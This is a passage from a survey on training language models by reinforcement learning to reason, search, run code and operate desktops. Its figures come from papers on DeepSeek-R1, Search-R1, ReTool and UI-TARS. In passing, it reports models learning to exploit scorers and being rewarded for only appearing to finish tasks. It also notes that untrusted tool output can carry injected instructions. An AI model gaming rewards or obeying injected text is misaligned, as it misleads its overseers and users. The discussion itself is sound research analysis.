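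1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward `r_i`.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's *advantage*, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations: `A_i = (r_i − mean) / std`.
4. Training changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

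Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other groups of eight come out as follows:

| Correct answers | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
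| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 or 1 | no signal | no signal |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong. A question that the model always or never answers correctly has no effect, because every answer's score equals the average for that question.

The full objective restrains each update in two ways:

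`min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × KL`

Here `ρ_i` is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

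*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a model takes a wrong turn, writes "wait", and recovers, training reinforces all three. But wrong turns are also common in answers that fail, while recoveries mostly appear in answers that succeed, so over many groups of answers, training should strengthen the habit of recovering. This would explain how a model can learn to check its work without being rewarded for checking.

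### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first tested how well a model could learn to reason from an outcome reward, without human examples of reasoning. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had been trained only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the resulting model R1-Zero. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers, but gave it no advice about how to reason. The reward was the sum of a score for the right answer and a score for using the markers. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, which took about 198 hours on 512 chips.

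With one attempt per question, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. DeepSeek had removed text that matched the test questions from the training data, though its filter could not catch paraphrases. The finished R1 solved 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, which was set after its training, so leaked questions probably explain little of the gain.

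Without any scripting, the model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check results and try alternatives. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. In one algebra problem, the model interrupted its solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then went back to the original equation. Word counts are a rough measure, and part of the surge may be due to longer answers, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200.

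The model may also have picked up these habits from its pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check, it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released a month before o1, with the same kind of reward. That model reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its makers had fine-tuned conventionally. Copying o1 therefore can't be the whole explanation, but both models could have learned the habits from human writing, since people had written "wait, that's wrong" on the web long before o1.

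The trained model also adjusts how much it plans to suit the problem, whereas in Tree of Thoughts people had set the amount in advance. R1 used under 100 tokens on 1 + 1, under 7,000 on the simpler problems from 2024 mathematics contests, and over 18,000 on the hardest. Worked examples in the prompt, on which ReAct had depended, consistently lowered R1's performance. R1 could plan without the scaffold's instructions and examples, so by that test it had internalized this kind of planning.

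### The search that DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek also tried to build the search outside the model. It used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising moves more deeply than others and was the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, and a second model guided the search by estimating the value of each partial solution. They then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process.

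DeepSeek's search method did not scale, because a model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a Go player can move. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The method also relied on a second model's judgments, and DeepSeek could not train that model to make fine enough distinctions. Rewarding individual steps failed for related reasons. Steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily learn to exploit the scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* presents these as DeepSeek's own setbacks and does not conclude that the methods can't work.

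Search outside the model still helped after a model had learned to reason. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74 to 93 percent by sampling 1,000 answers per question and ranking them with a learned scoring function. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and used a program to choose which 50 solutions to submit for each problem. The system scored 213 points, while random selection would have averaged 156. Sampling helped far less without reasoning training, as a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. Those answers were generated independently, so no attempt could learn from another's errors, as later steps in a single long chain of thought can learn from earlier ones.

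### Making the reasoning readable again

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand examples of conversational reasoning, which people and another model had rewritten from R1-Zero's output. It then applied reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them selected from the improved model's correct answers. A second round of reinforcement learning also covered helpfulness and safety.

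During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, language mixing got steadily worse without this reward. With it, the model stayed consistent but did slightly worse at coding. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that the lively first-person style of R1's reasoning reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and should not be taken as a sign of humanlike intelligence. Cotton-Barratt had feared in 2023 that training for results would pull an agent's text away from ordinary language. Language mixing is a mild early case of this, and developers could correct most of it with a small loss in coding performance. The test does not show whether readable reasoning also reveals the real causes of an answer.

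### Does reinforcement learning create the ability or bring it out?

R1-Zero's results suggest that reinforcement learning taught a model to plan. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that the base model could already solve the same problems, and that training only made correct reasoning more likely to appear.

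They tested this with *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. With *k* = 1 it measures ordinary accuracy, and with *k* in the hundreds it shows which problems a model can solve at all. Suppose training raises a base model's success rate on problem A from 10 to 90 percent but lowers its rate on problem B from 1 percent to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

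Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Each base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

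Lucky guesses might have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such questions in one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where code has to pass every test. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that it was already likely to write answers of that kind. This check used only two problems.

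By contrast, a small model distilled from R1, meaning fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning, beat its base model no matter how many attempts the two were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can add new reasoning patterns, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly reuses old ones. Consistent with this, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 32-billion-weight model scored 47.0 percent on the AIME after its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when fine-tuned on R1's output instead.

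DeepSeek also gives the base model much of the credit. It says that V3-Base had seen a large amount of reasoning in pretraining, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had brought no real improvement on the AIME, while the larger models improved substantially.

### Why training narrows a model, and how it might extend one

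Wang and colleagues offer a reason for the losses at high *k*. They prove that, without a KL penalty, policy gradient keeps reducing the variety of a model's answers even after it gets every training problem right. In their experiments the model ended up with a single route for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs then declined. With the penalty, the probability of a next step *k* settles at either zero or a value proportional to

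`q_base(k) × exp(p(k) / λ)`

where `q_base(k)` is the base model's probability for that step, `p(k)` is the chance that the step belongs to a successful route, and λ is the strength of the penalty. This preserves variety, but a good step that the base model rarely takes will stay fairly rare unless λ is small.

The theory only partly fits the experiments. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower, whereas a penalty that protected variety should have raised it. They also made the trained model's sampling more random to match the base model's variety, and it still fell behind. Wang and colleagues worked with a one-layer model on small networks, so the mechanism their proofs identify may operate in large models, but the proofs don't show how much of the loss it causes there.

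Other researchers dispute the idea that the base model sets a ceiling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks. The arithmetic of GRPO makes this plausible. Suppose a problem requires three skills and the base model manages each once in 100 attempts. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 answers will almost never include a success to learn from. If training on easier problems first raises each skill to 90 percent, the model will solve the full problem 73 percent of the time. The ability is new as measured by pass@256, although the base model could already perform each skill occasionally.

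The example also shows that the dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, and Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Their claim is about realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand, and about particular training runs. The models in their main experiments had 7 to 32 billion weights, and the researchers left open whether much more training would let a model solve problems its base model cannot. They suggested that this might require interaction with an environment over many turns, which could supply experience that reasoning alone would not. Their evidence is strong for the training methods of early 2025, but it does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

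### Where the ability lies

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability, most of the planning skill is in the weights before training starts. Tests that give a base model one attempt per problem will then underestimate what it can do, and bringing out the rest may be cheap. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the computing for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the base model. If the training instead builds new ability, testing the base model cannot reveal it, and the result depends more on what the reward favours. This second possibility is also more relevant to whether such training could form goals.

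Even if the base model could already produce every line of reasoning that R1 used, training R1 shifted work from the scaffold to the model. Pass@k counts a success if any of k attempts is correct, but identifying the correct attempt requires an answer key. A developer who sampled the base model 256 times would need a scaffold to generate the attempts and a reliable way to pick the right one, which often doesn't exist outside mathematics and programming. R1 usually reached the right answer on its first attempt, because its weights now governed which line of reasoning to follow, when to doubt it and when to stop. It made those choices only within its own text, since it could not yet use a search engine or a calculator.

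## 2023 to 2025: tool calls become part of what the model learns

In early 2023, an agent called a tool by writing a command in a format described in its prompt, and the scaffold searched the reply for that command. If the model got the format wrong, the tool didn't run. Developers first addressed this by training models on examples of correctly formatted calls. From early 2025, they also connected models to live tools during reinforcement learning, so that the result of a whole attempt shaped whether, when and how often the model called a tool.

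### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to call tools shortly before AutoGPT appeared. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Paying people to mark where a tool would help is expensive, and people may find different calls useful than a model does. The researchers therefore had the model label its own training data:

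1. A prompt with a few handwritten examples asks the model to insert tool calls into ordinary web text.
2. A program runs each call and records the result.
3. The program keeps a call only if the result makes the text after it easier for the model to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the text with the surviving calls left in.

The third step uses the model's *loss*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually follow. The program keeps a call if

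`L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ`

where `L⁺` is the loss when the model has both the call and its result, `L⁻` is the loss without the result, and τ is a threshold. For `L⁻` the program takes the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no answer, so a call gets no credit for a hint contained in its own wording. Only the next five tokens count, and nearer ones count more.

For example, the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test" might have a calculator call just before "29%". To keep the arithmetic short, this example counts only the loss on the token "29". If the model gives that token a probability of 5 percent without the calculator's result and 60 percent with it, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.5. With a threshold of 1, that drop of 2.5 is large enough to keep the call.

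This rule rewards better prediction, even when the result wouldn't help a reader. In an advertisement that began "Catch this fast train to success!", a Wikipedia search returned a passage about a Canadian rock single, which still lowered the loss by 0.92. The method was also inefficient, since over a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

On ASDiv, a set of school arithmetic problems, Toolformer scored 40.4 percent, compared with 7.5 for the original GPT-J and 14.0 for GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large. With its tools switched off, Toolformer scored 14.8, probably because it had trained on many worked calculations.

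The software around Toolformer still partly determined when it called a tool. Text-generating software normally picks the most likely next token, and under that rule Toolformer called a tool on only 8.5 percent of the questions in one set. Schick and colleagues changed the rule so that a call began whenever the token that marks the start of a call was among the ten most likely. Toolformer then called a tool on every question, and its accuracy rose from 19.3 to 26.3 percent. They also allowed only one call per input, in case the model got stuck calling tools forever. Because the training data contained each call in isolation, Toolformer could not pass one tool's result to another or reword a failed search.

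### Function calling

Commercial models followed on 13 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to detect when a request needed a function and to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. A developer sends the model a description of each available function and its arguments. Given the question "What's the weather like in Boston?", the model returns a call to `get_current_weather` with the place and temperature unit filled in. Willison pointed out the same day that the developer's code still runs the function and passes back the result, which makes this in effect the ReAct pattern.

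Fine-tuning put the tool-call format into the model's weights, along with an initial ability to judge whether to call a tool at all. Developers no longer had to teach the model a command syntax through examples, though they could still tell it to call a particular function. Sang and colleagues nevertheless count function calling as part of the pipeline era, because the model produced single requests that a surrounding system handled.

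Fine-tuning on examples has the same weakness for tools as for planning. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way generalize poorly to unfamiliar or complicated tool use. Training a model directly on its final answers is also difficult when the model uses a search engine, because ordinary training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the final error, and it cannot trace that effect through an outside program. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the finished attempt.

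### Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) applied DeepSeek's approach to models connected to a search engine. *ReSearch* (2025) presented much the same idea that month. Jin and colleagues used open Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In a short prompt, they instructed the model to reason first, and to put any search query and its final answer between particular markers. The prompt allowed the model to search if it lacked some knowledge, but included no sample searches.

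Each training attempt, called a *rollout*, went as follows:

1. The model writes until it has completed a query or an answer.
2. After a query, the program pauses the model, runs the search and pastes in the three best passages. The model then continues from the longer text.
3. If the model has written neither a query nor an answer, the program adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets it continue.
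4. The attempt ends with an answer, or after four actions.
5. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 if it does not.

The reward gives no credit for searching itself, so a model learns to search more only if attempts with searches end in correct answers more often than attempts without them. Early in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. After about 100 steps, they grew longer again, and the model searched more often.

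### Keeping tool output out of the loss

A finished rollout mixes the model's own text with passages from Wikipedia. Standard training adjusts the probability of every token in the rollout, so it would treat the passages as if the model had written them. It would make the model more likely to generate those passages after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one, and neither change helps the model search.

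Jin and colleagues therefore *masked* the retrieved text, which means leaving it out of the calculation:

`objective = Σ I(t) × g(t) / Σ I(t)`, summed over all tokens t

Here `g(t)` is the clipped term for one token, as in GRPO, and the mask `I(t)` is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the search engine. Suppose the model writes 150 tokens and the search engine returns 450. Without the mask, three quarters of the terms would be for text retrieved from Wikipedia. With it, the retrieved passages stay in the context window and still affect what the model writes next, but only the 150 tokens the model wrote contribute to the training objective.

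Masking raised the average score on seven sets of questions from 34.3 to 43.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.2 to 30.3 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model.

### A question about perfume

One of the test questions was "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" A model trained with similar reinforcement learning but no search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The table below shows the Search-R1 model's attempt, and the last column shows what the mask would do with each part in training.

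| Step | Text | Source | Counts in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasons that it must identify the singer; searches for "Curious fragrance information" | Model | Yes |
| 2 | A passage saying that Curious is a Britney Spears perfume | Search engine | No |
| 3 | Reasons that it needs her birthplace; searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" | Model | Yes |
| 4 | A passage saying that she was born in McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
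| 5 | Searches for "McComb, Mississippi location" | Model | Yes |
| 6 | A passage about the city of McComb | Search engine | No |
| 7 | Answers "McComb, Mississippi" | Model | Yes |

Nobody scripted the order of these searches. The second query depends on a name the model found through the first. Toolformer could not have searched this way with its single call.

The search at step 5 was unnecessary. Jin and colleagues interpret it as the model checking its own conclusion, but just before searching, the model wrote that it still needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" was, which looks more like confusion. An outcome reward does little to discourage such calls, because a correct answer earns 1 however many searches came before it. Qian and colleagues also criticize rewards that check only the answer, because an agent may call several tools with many different arguments,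 and a single score at the end does not identify which call was wrong.

### What the training added

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with other ways of using a 7-billion Qwen model. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Prompts that alternate reasoning and search | 13.3 | 23.9 |
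| One search, run by the program before the model answers | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 43.1 |

Before training, this model did better when a program ran the searches than when it was prompted to do some of the searching itself. After training, the reverse was true, and the model also improved on five question sets that the researchers had not used in training. Smaller models gained less. The best 3-billion-parameter version averaged 32.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent when the program ran a single search.

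The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning when to search and how much from learning to extract an answer from a passage. The single-search method used a model without reinforcement learning, and the model trained with reinforcement learning but without search was given no passages. A model trained with reinforcement learning to answer from one fixed search would separate the two effects, but the results table doesn't include one.

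### Learning to use code

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used the same kind of training to teach a model with 32 billion weights to run code during mathematical reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on written solutions in which an automatic procedure had replaced hand calculations with code and its output, discarding any solution whose final answer was wrong. They then used reinforcement learning with a live code interpreter. A correct answer earned +1 and anything else −1, with no bonus for code that ran. They excluded the interpreter's results and error messages from the training loss.

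The starting model solved 26.7 percent of the 2024 AIME, and fine-tuning on the code examples raised this to 40.9 percent. A version trained by reinforcement learning on text alone reached 40.0 percent after 1,080 steps. The version that was fine-tuned on the examples and then trained by reinforcement learning with a live interpreter reached 67.0 percent after 400 steps. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from practice with the interpreter, after the examples had shown the model how to use it.

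The model's answers also shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, because a few lines of code replaced pages of arithmetic. It began using code earlier in its answers, and its programs became nearly five times as long. In one attempt, its code failed because a function was undefined. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and corrected the code. Feng and colleagues call this behavior emergent, since they had not trained the model specifically to repair code. But the long reasoning in the fine-tuning data may well have contained similar corrections in words, so the model may not have developed the behavior on its own.

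By the end, about 98 percent of answers contained code. The model had learned a lot about when and how to call the interpreter, but the experiment shows little about whether it could tell when a tool was unnecessary, because competition problems nearly always involve calculation and the reward did not penalize calls.

### Deep research

Google was the first company to offer an agent called Deep Research, which searches the web repeatedly and writes a report. Sang and colleagues say that its early versions relied on a carefully engineered pipeline to manage the searches and the writing. OpenAI released a competing agent, built differently, on 2 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained a version of its forthcoming o3 model end to end, by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. OpenAI says in its safety documentation that the model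 learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python this way, and that some of the tasks had known answers that a program could grade.

In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, product leads Josh Tobin and Isa Fulford explained why they chose end-to-end training. Tobin had previously built agents at a startup as a graph of operations, in which people fixed the overall sequence and language models made decisions at some points. This approach produced prototypes quickly but broke down in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models were also poor at making these decisions because they had been trained only on things that looked similar. Fulford still recommended the graph for specific, predictable workflows.

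The published scores support this account only in part. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in over 100 subjects, deep research scored 26.6 percent and o1 scored 9.1, but only deep research had a browser and Python. GAIA, which tests assistants on practical questions that require browsing and other tools, gives a better comparison. Deep research averaged 67.4 percent with one attempt per question, a modest lead over the previous best system's 63.6. On OpenAI's own expert-level tasks, the success rate rose with the number of tool calls permitted.

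Sang and colleagues identify two difficulties with training agents like this one. First, the open web is full of unreliable text, and an outcome reward may encourage a model to rely on a false source that happens to lead to the expected answer. Second, a research report has no answer key, so trainers need another way to score qualities such as insight.

Deep research was trained end to end on the agent's success, contrary to the first premise of the 2023 safety argument. The same weights produce both the plan and the tool calls, and the training rewards them together. Tobin justified this approach with a rule of machine learning, "you get what you optimize for". He meant it as advice for building better products, but it also describes the problem of misspecified rewards.

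### o3

OpenAI extended this training to a general model on 16 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) says that reinforcement learning taught o3 and the smaller o4-mini how to use tools and how to reason about when to use them. The models can call tools partway through their chain of thought, and OpenAI's system card lists examples such as searching the web, analysing data in Python and cropping an image to examine part of it. When asked how summer energy use in California will compare with last year's, o3 can look up utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. If a search turns up little, it can try another. Fortune (2025) described a demonstration in which o3 studied a photo of a physics poster from 2015 and then searched for newer research to compare with it, without being specifically told to search.

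OpenAI's o3 averaged 98.4 percent on the 2025 AIME when it could use Python. OpenAI cautioned against comparing this score with those of models that had no tools, since a computer makes the exam much easier. A model that can browse can also find the answers to a published test online. OpenAI blocked sites where this had happened, used another model to check every attempt, and counted suspicious ones as wrong.

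o3 also set a record on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, without a scaffold custom-built for the model. Function calling remained as the way for developers to connect their own tools.

### Kimi K2 and invented practice

Search-R1 needed one search engine, and ReTool needed one interpreter. A general agent has to handle thousands of tools, including some that were not included in its training, and connecting them all to a training system is slow and sometimes risky. The Chinese company Moonshot used synthetic data to address this problem in its 2025 model, Kimi K2. Sang and colleagues report that Moonshot generated tool-use trajectories (records of whole attempts, including calls and results) on a large scale and combined them with several stages of reinforcement learning.

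The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, describes one way to make such data. The developers expanded existing descriptions of software interfaces into a wider range of invented tools and worked out which tools depend on the results of others. A simulator then generated tasks with explicit success criteria. Easy tasks needed one tool, medium tasks needed several that depended on each other, and hard tasks needed a long sequence with branches and errors to recover from. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) derives multi-turn trajectories from ordinary text, without a predefined set of tools.

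Simulated practice takes few resources, and mistaken commands do no damage. But a simulated tool returns results that its designers wrote or another model generated to be plausible, so a model might learn habits that fail with real tools. Live training, as in Search-R1, avoids this problem but requires running the real tool for every attempt.

### What stayed outside the model

These methods trained the model's decisions about using tools, but the tools themselves remained ordinary software, and their settings still affected results. When Jin and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model one passage per search instead of three, its average score fell from 43.1 to 37.5 percent. With five passages it scored 40.0 percent, possibly because the extra passages were often irrelevant and the model learned to rely less on what it found.

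Enforcement of limits also stayed in code. Search-R1's prompt allowed unlimited searches, but the program ended every attempt after four actions. Tobin, though confident in training, advised against training hard rules into a model. If an agent must never touch a certain database, he said, developers should put that rule in human-written logic.

Masking prevents the model from learning to write the retrieved text, but the text still enters the context window and can influence the next action. OpenAI warned in its 2023 function-calling announcement that untrusted tool output could contain instructions that make a model take unintended actions. It recommended using only trusted tools and asking the user to confirm before the program sent an email, posted online or bought something. A model that decides for itself to read dozens of web pages reads far more untrusted text than one that makes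 a single call, so such safeguards matter more after this training.

By late 2026, tool use is a routine part of training leading models. OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT but still develops deep research. According to update notes on the Portuguese edition of the launch page, OpenAI's *Apresentamos a deep research* (2025), users have been able to connect the agent to other applications since February 2026, and to any tool that supports MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. They can also restrict its searches to sites they trust, watch its progress and interrupt a run to redirect it. Within those limits, the model chooses what to look up and when to stop.

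## Late 2024 to 2026: models are trained to operate computers directly

A tool call works only if someone has written a function for the model to call. Much software has no such function, because its makers designed it for people using a screen and a mouse. An agent can still operate it through the *graphical user interface* (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. In 2023 and 2024, developers added programs to the scaffold to translate between the screen and the model. From late 2024, AI companies trained models to read the screen and move the mouse themselves.

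### Programs that read the screen for the model

*AppAgent* (2023) describes an early agent for smartphones. At each step, the model received a screenshot and an XML file listing the elements on the screen that respond to touch. A program numbered the elements and drew the numbers over the screenshot. The model picked from four basic functions, writing `tap(5)` to tap element 5 or `swipe(21, "up", "medium")` to swipe on element 21. The program then performed the gesture at that element's position.

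An agent that depends on such a file can't work where the system doesn't supply one. *Mobile-Agent* (2024) instead used separate vision tools that read the text on the screen and recognised icons to find where to tap, while the language model planned the steps.

General models needed this help because they were bad at working out where on the screen to click. *SPA-Bench* (2024), a comparison of smartphone agents, reports that they often struggled to connect what they saw with screen coordinates. On ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find a screen element from a description, GPT-4o located the right element 18.3 percent of the time by itself and 81.4 percent of the time with a second model that specialised in locating elements.

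### A test on real desktops

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most later work uses. Its 369 tasks use real programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. They run in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer inside a real one. After each attempt, a script checks the result, for example whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser, and software can then reset the machine.

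Test environments before OSWorld restricted the actions agents could take, and could leave out right-clicking or holding Ctrl to select several items. OSWorld accepts any mouse or keyboard action, written as code such as `click(300, 540)`, and adds three signals for waiting, finishing and declaring a task impossible. People completed 72.4 percent of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.2 percent. The models misjudged coordinates, repeated actions and handled unexpected windows poorly.

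### From screenshot to click in one model

Anthropic released computer use for its Claude models in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. Neither company explained its training in much detail. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gave a fuller account of its own model that January. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, describe this cycle:

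1. The program gives the model the instruction, its earlier thoughts and actions, and the latest few screenshots.
2. The model writes a thought about what to do next.
3. It writes an action, such as `Click(x, y)`, `Type(content)` or `Scroll(x, y, direction)`. Coordinates are relative to the size of the screen, so a point 90 percent of the way across and 10 percent of the way down a 1920 × 1080 screen is pixel (1728, 108).
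4. The program performs the action and takes a new screenshot.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes `Finished()`, or `CallUser()` when it needs a person, for instance to log in.

The 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS scored 89.5 percent on ScreenSpot without a helper, so it had learned to locate elements itself, at least on ordinary screens. Professional software was much harder because some icons measure only about 10 by 10 pixels. On a test with such software, the largest UI-TARS model located 38.1 percent of the targets, and GPT-4o located 0.8 percent.

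### Learning from recorded sessions

Qin and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes both text and images. They first trained it to describe screens, locate elements and predict the next action in recorded sessions, and added about 6 million illustrated software tutorials to the training data. They then continued training on the best of this data.

Recordings show where people clicked but not why, so the researchers had models write the missing thoughts. In one method, they gave a model the next recorded action and had it write a thought leading up to it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such a thought may match the action only superficially, without having caused it. In the other, an early version of UI-TARS wrote several pairs of thoughts and actions without being given the recorded action, and the researchers kept a thought if its action matched the recording. The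 first method in particular weakens the 2023 argument for readable agents, because it trains a model to write plausible reasons for actions that someone else had already chosen.

Like textbook proofs, recordings contain few mistakes to learn from. ByteDance therefore ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual machines, and annotators marked its errors and wrote corrections. They also wrote the best next step to take after an error. If the model had closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, the next step was to reopen the page.

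The last stage used these pairs in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimises

`−log σ(β log[π(a⁺) / π₀(a⁺)] − β log[π(a⁻) / π₀(a⁻)])`

Here `a⁺` is the corrected action and `a⁻` the mistaken one. `π` gives each action's probability under the model being trained, and `π₀` gives its probability under the model before this stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the corrected action gains probability relative to the mistaken one. DPO lets the model learn from failures, which plain imitation can't do, but people still have to identify the errors.

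### Reinforcement learning in virtual machines

ByteDance's next model learned from the outcomes of its own sessions. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes repeated rounds of further pretraining, fine-tuning on good sessions and reinforcement learning, with the improved model generating sessions for the next round. People still contributed, some by speaking their thoughts aloud while using their own computers, and others by watching the model work and accepting or replacing its proposed actions.

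Desktop tasks take much longer to attempt than math problems. A model can answer a math problem by generating text, but a desktop task also needs a running computer, which may crash. UI-TARS-2 took about 4 seconds per step before ByteDance compressed it, so a 100-step attempt would last nearly 7 minutes. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines at once and updated the weights as soon as enough attempts had finished, while the slower ones kept running.

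Interfaces also change between attempts. Sang and colleagues point out that a web page may have a new layout or a pop-up on the next visit, so experience from one attempt may not carry over. A pop-up can also make a model fail after it has made sound decisions, and the score then penalises those decisions.

The reward also arrives late, as a single score for dozens of actions. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, gives every action in an attempt the same credit. For UI-TARS-2, ByteDance used the older proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a second model to predict results. Early on, that model's predictions often moved in the opposite direction from the actual rewards, so ByteDance first trained it separately. PPO produced higher and steadier rewards than GRPO in ByteDance's tests.

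Many desktop tasks have no known correct answer to check against. For tasks on 690 websites, ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 itself to score each attempt from its text history and last five screenshots. ByteDance compared these judgments with human labels on 300 sessions. The F1 score, which balances missed successes against false ones, was 83.8 out of 100, but the judge passed failed attempts fairly often. ByteDance inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial sign that the model was exploiting this, though such a judge can still reward a model for only appearing to finish a task.

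Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 43.0 to 47.5 percent on OSWorld and from 64.6 to 73.3 percent on AndroidWorld, a test on phones, although most of the training tasks were in a browser. These gains probably understate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the model's fine-tuning data already included successful sessions from earlier rounds. During training on GUI tasks, the model's thoughts before each action became shorter, which left less text for a person to check, whereas R1-Zero's reasoning had grown longer. ByteDance suggests that an agent makes progress on these tasks mainly by acting, so it has less need to deliberate once it can predict the right click.

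### Generated desktops and practice sessions

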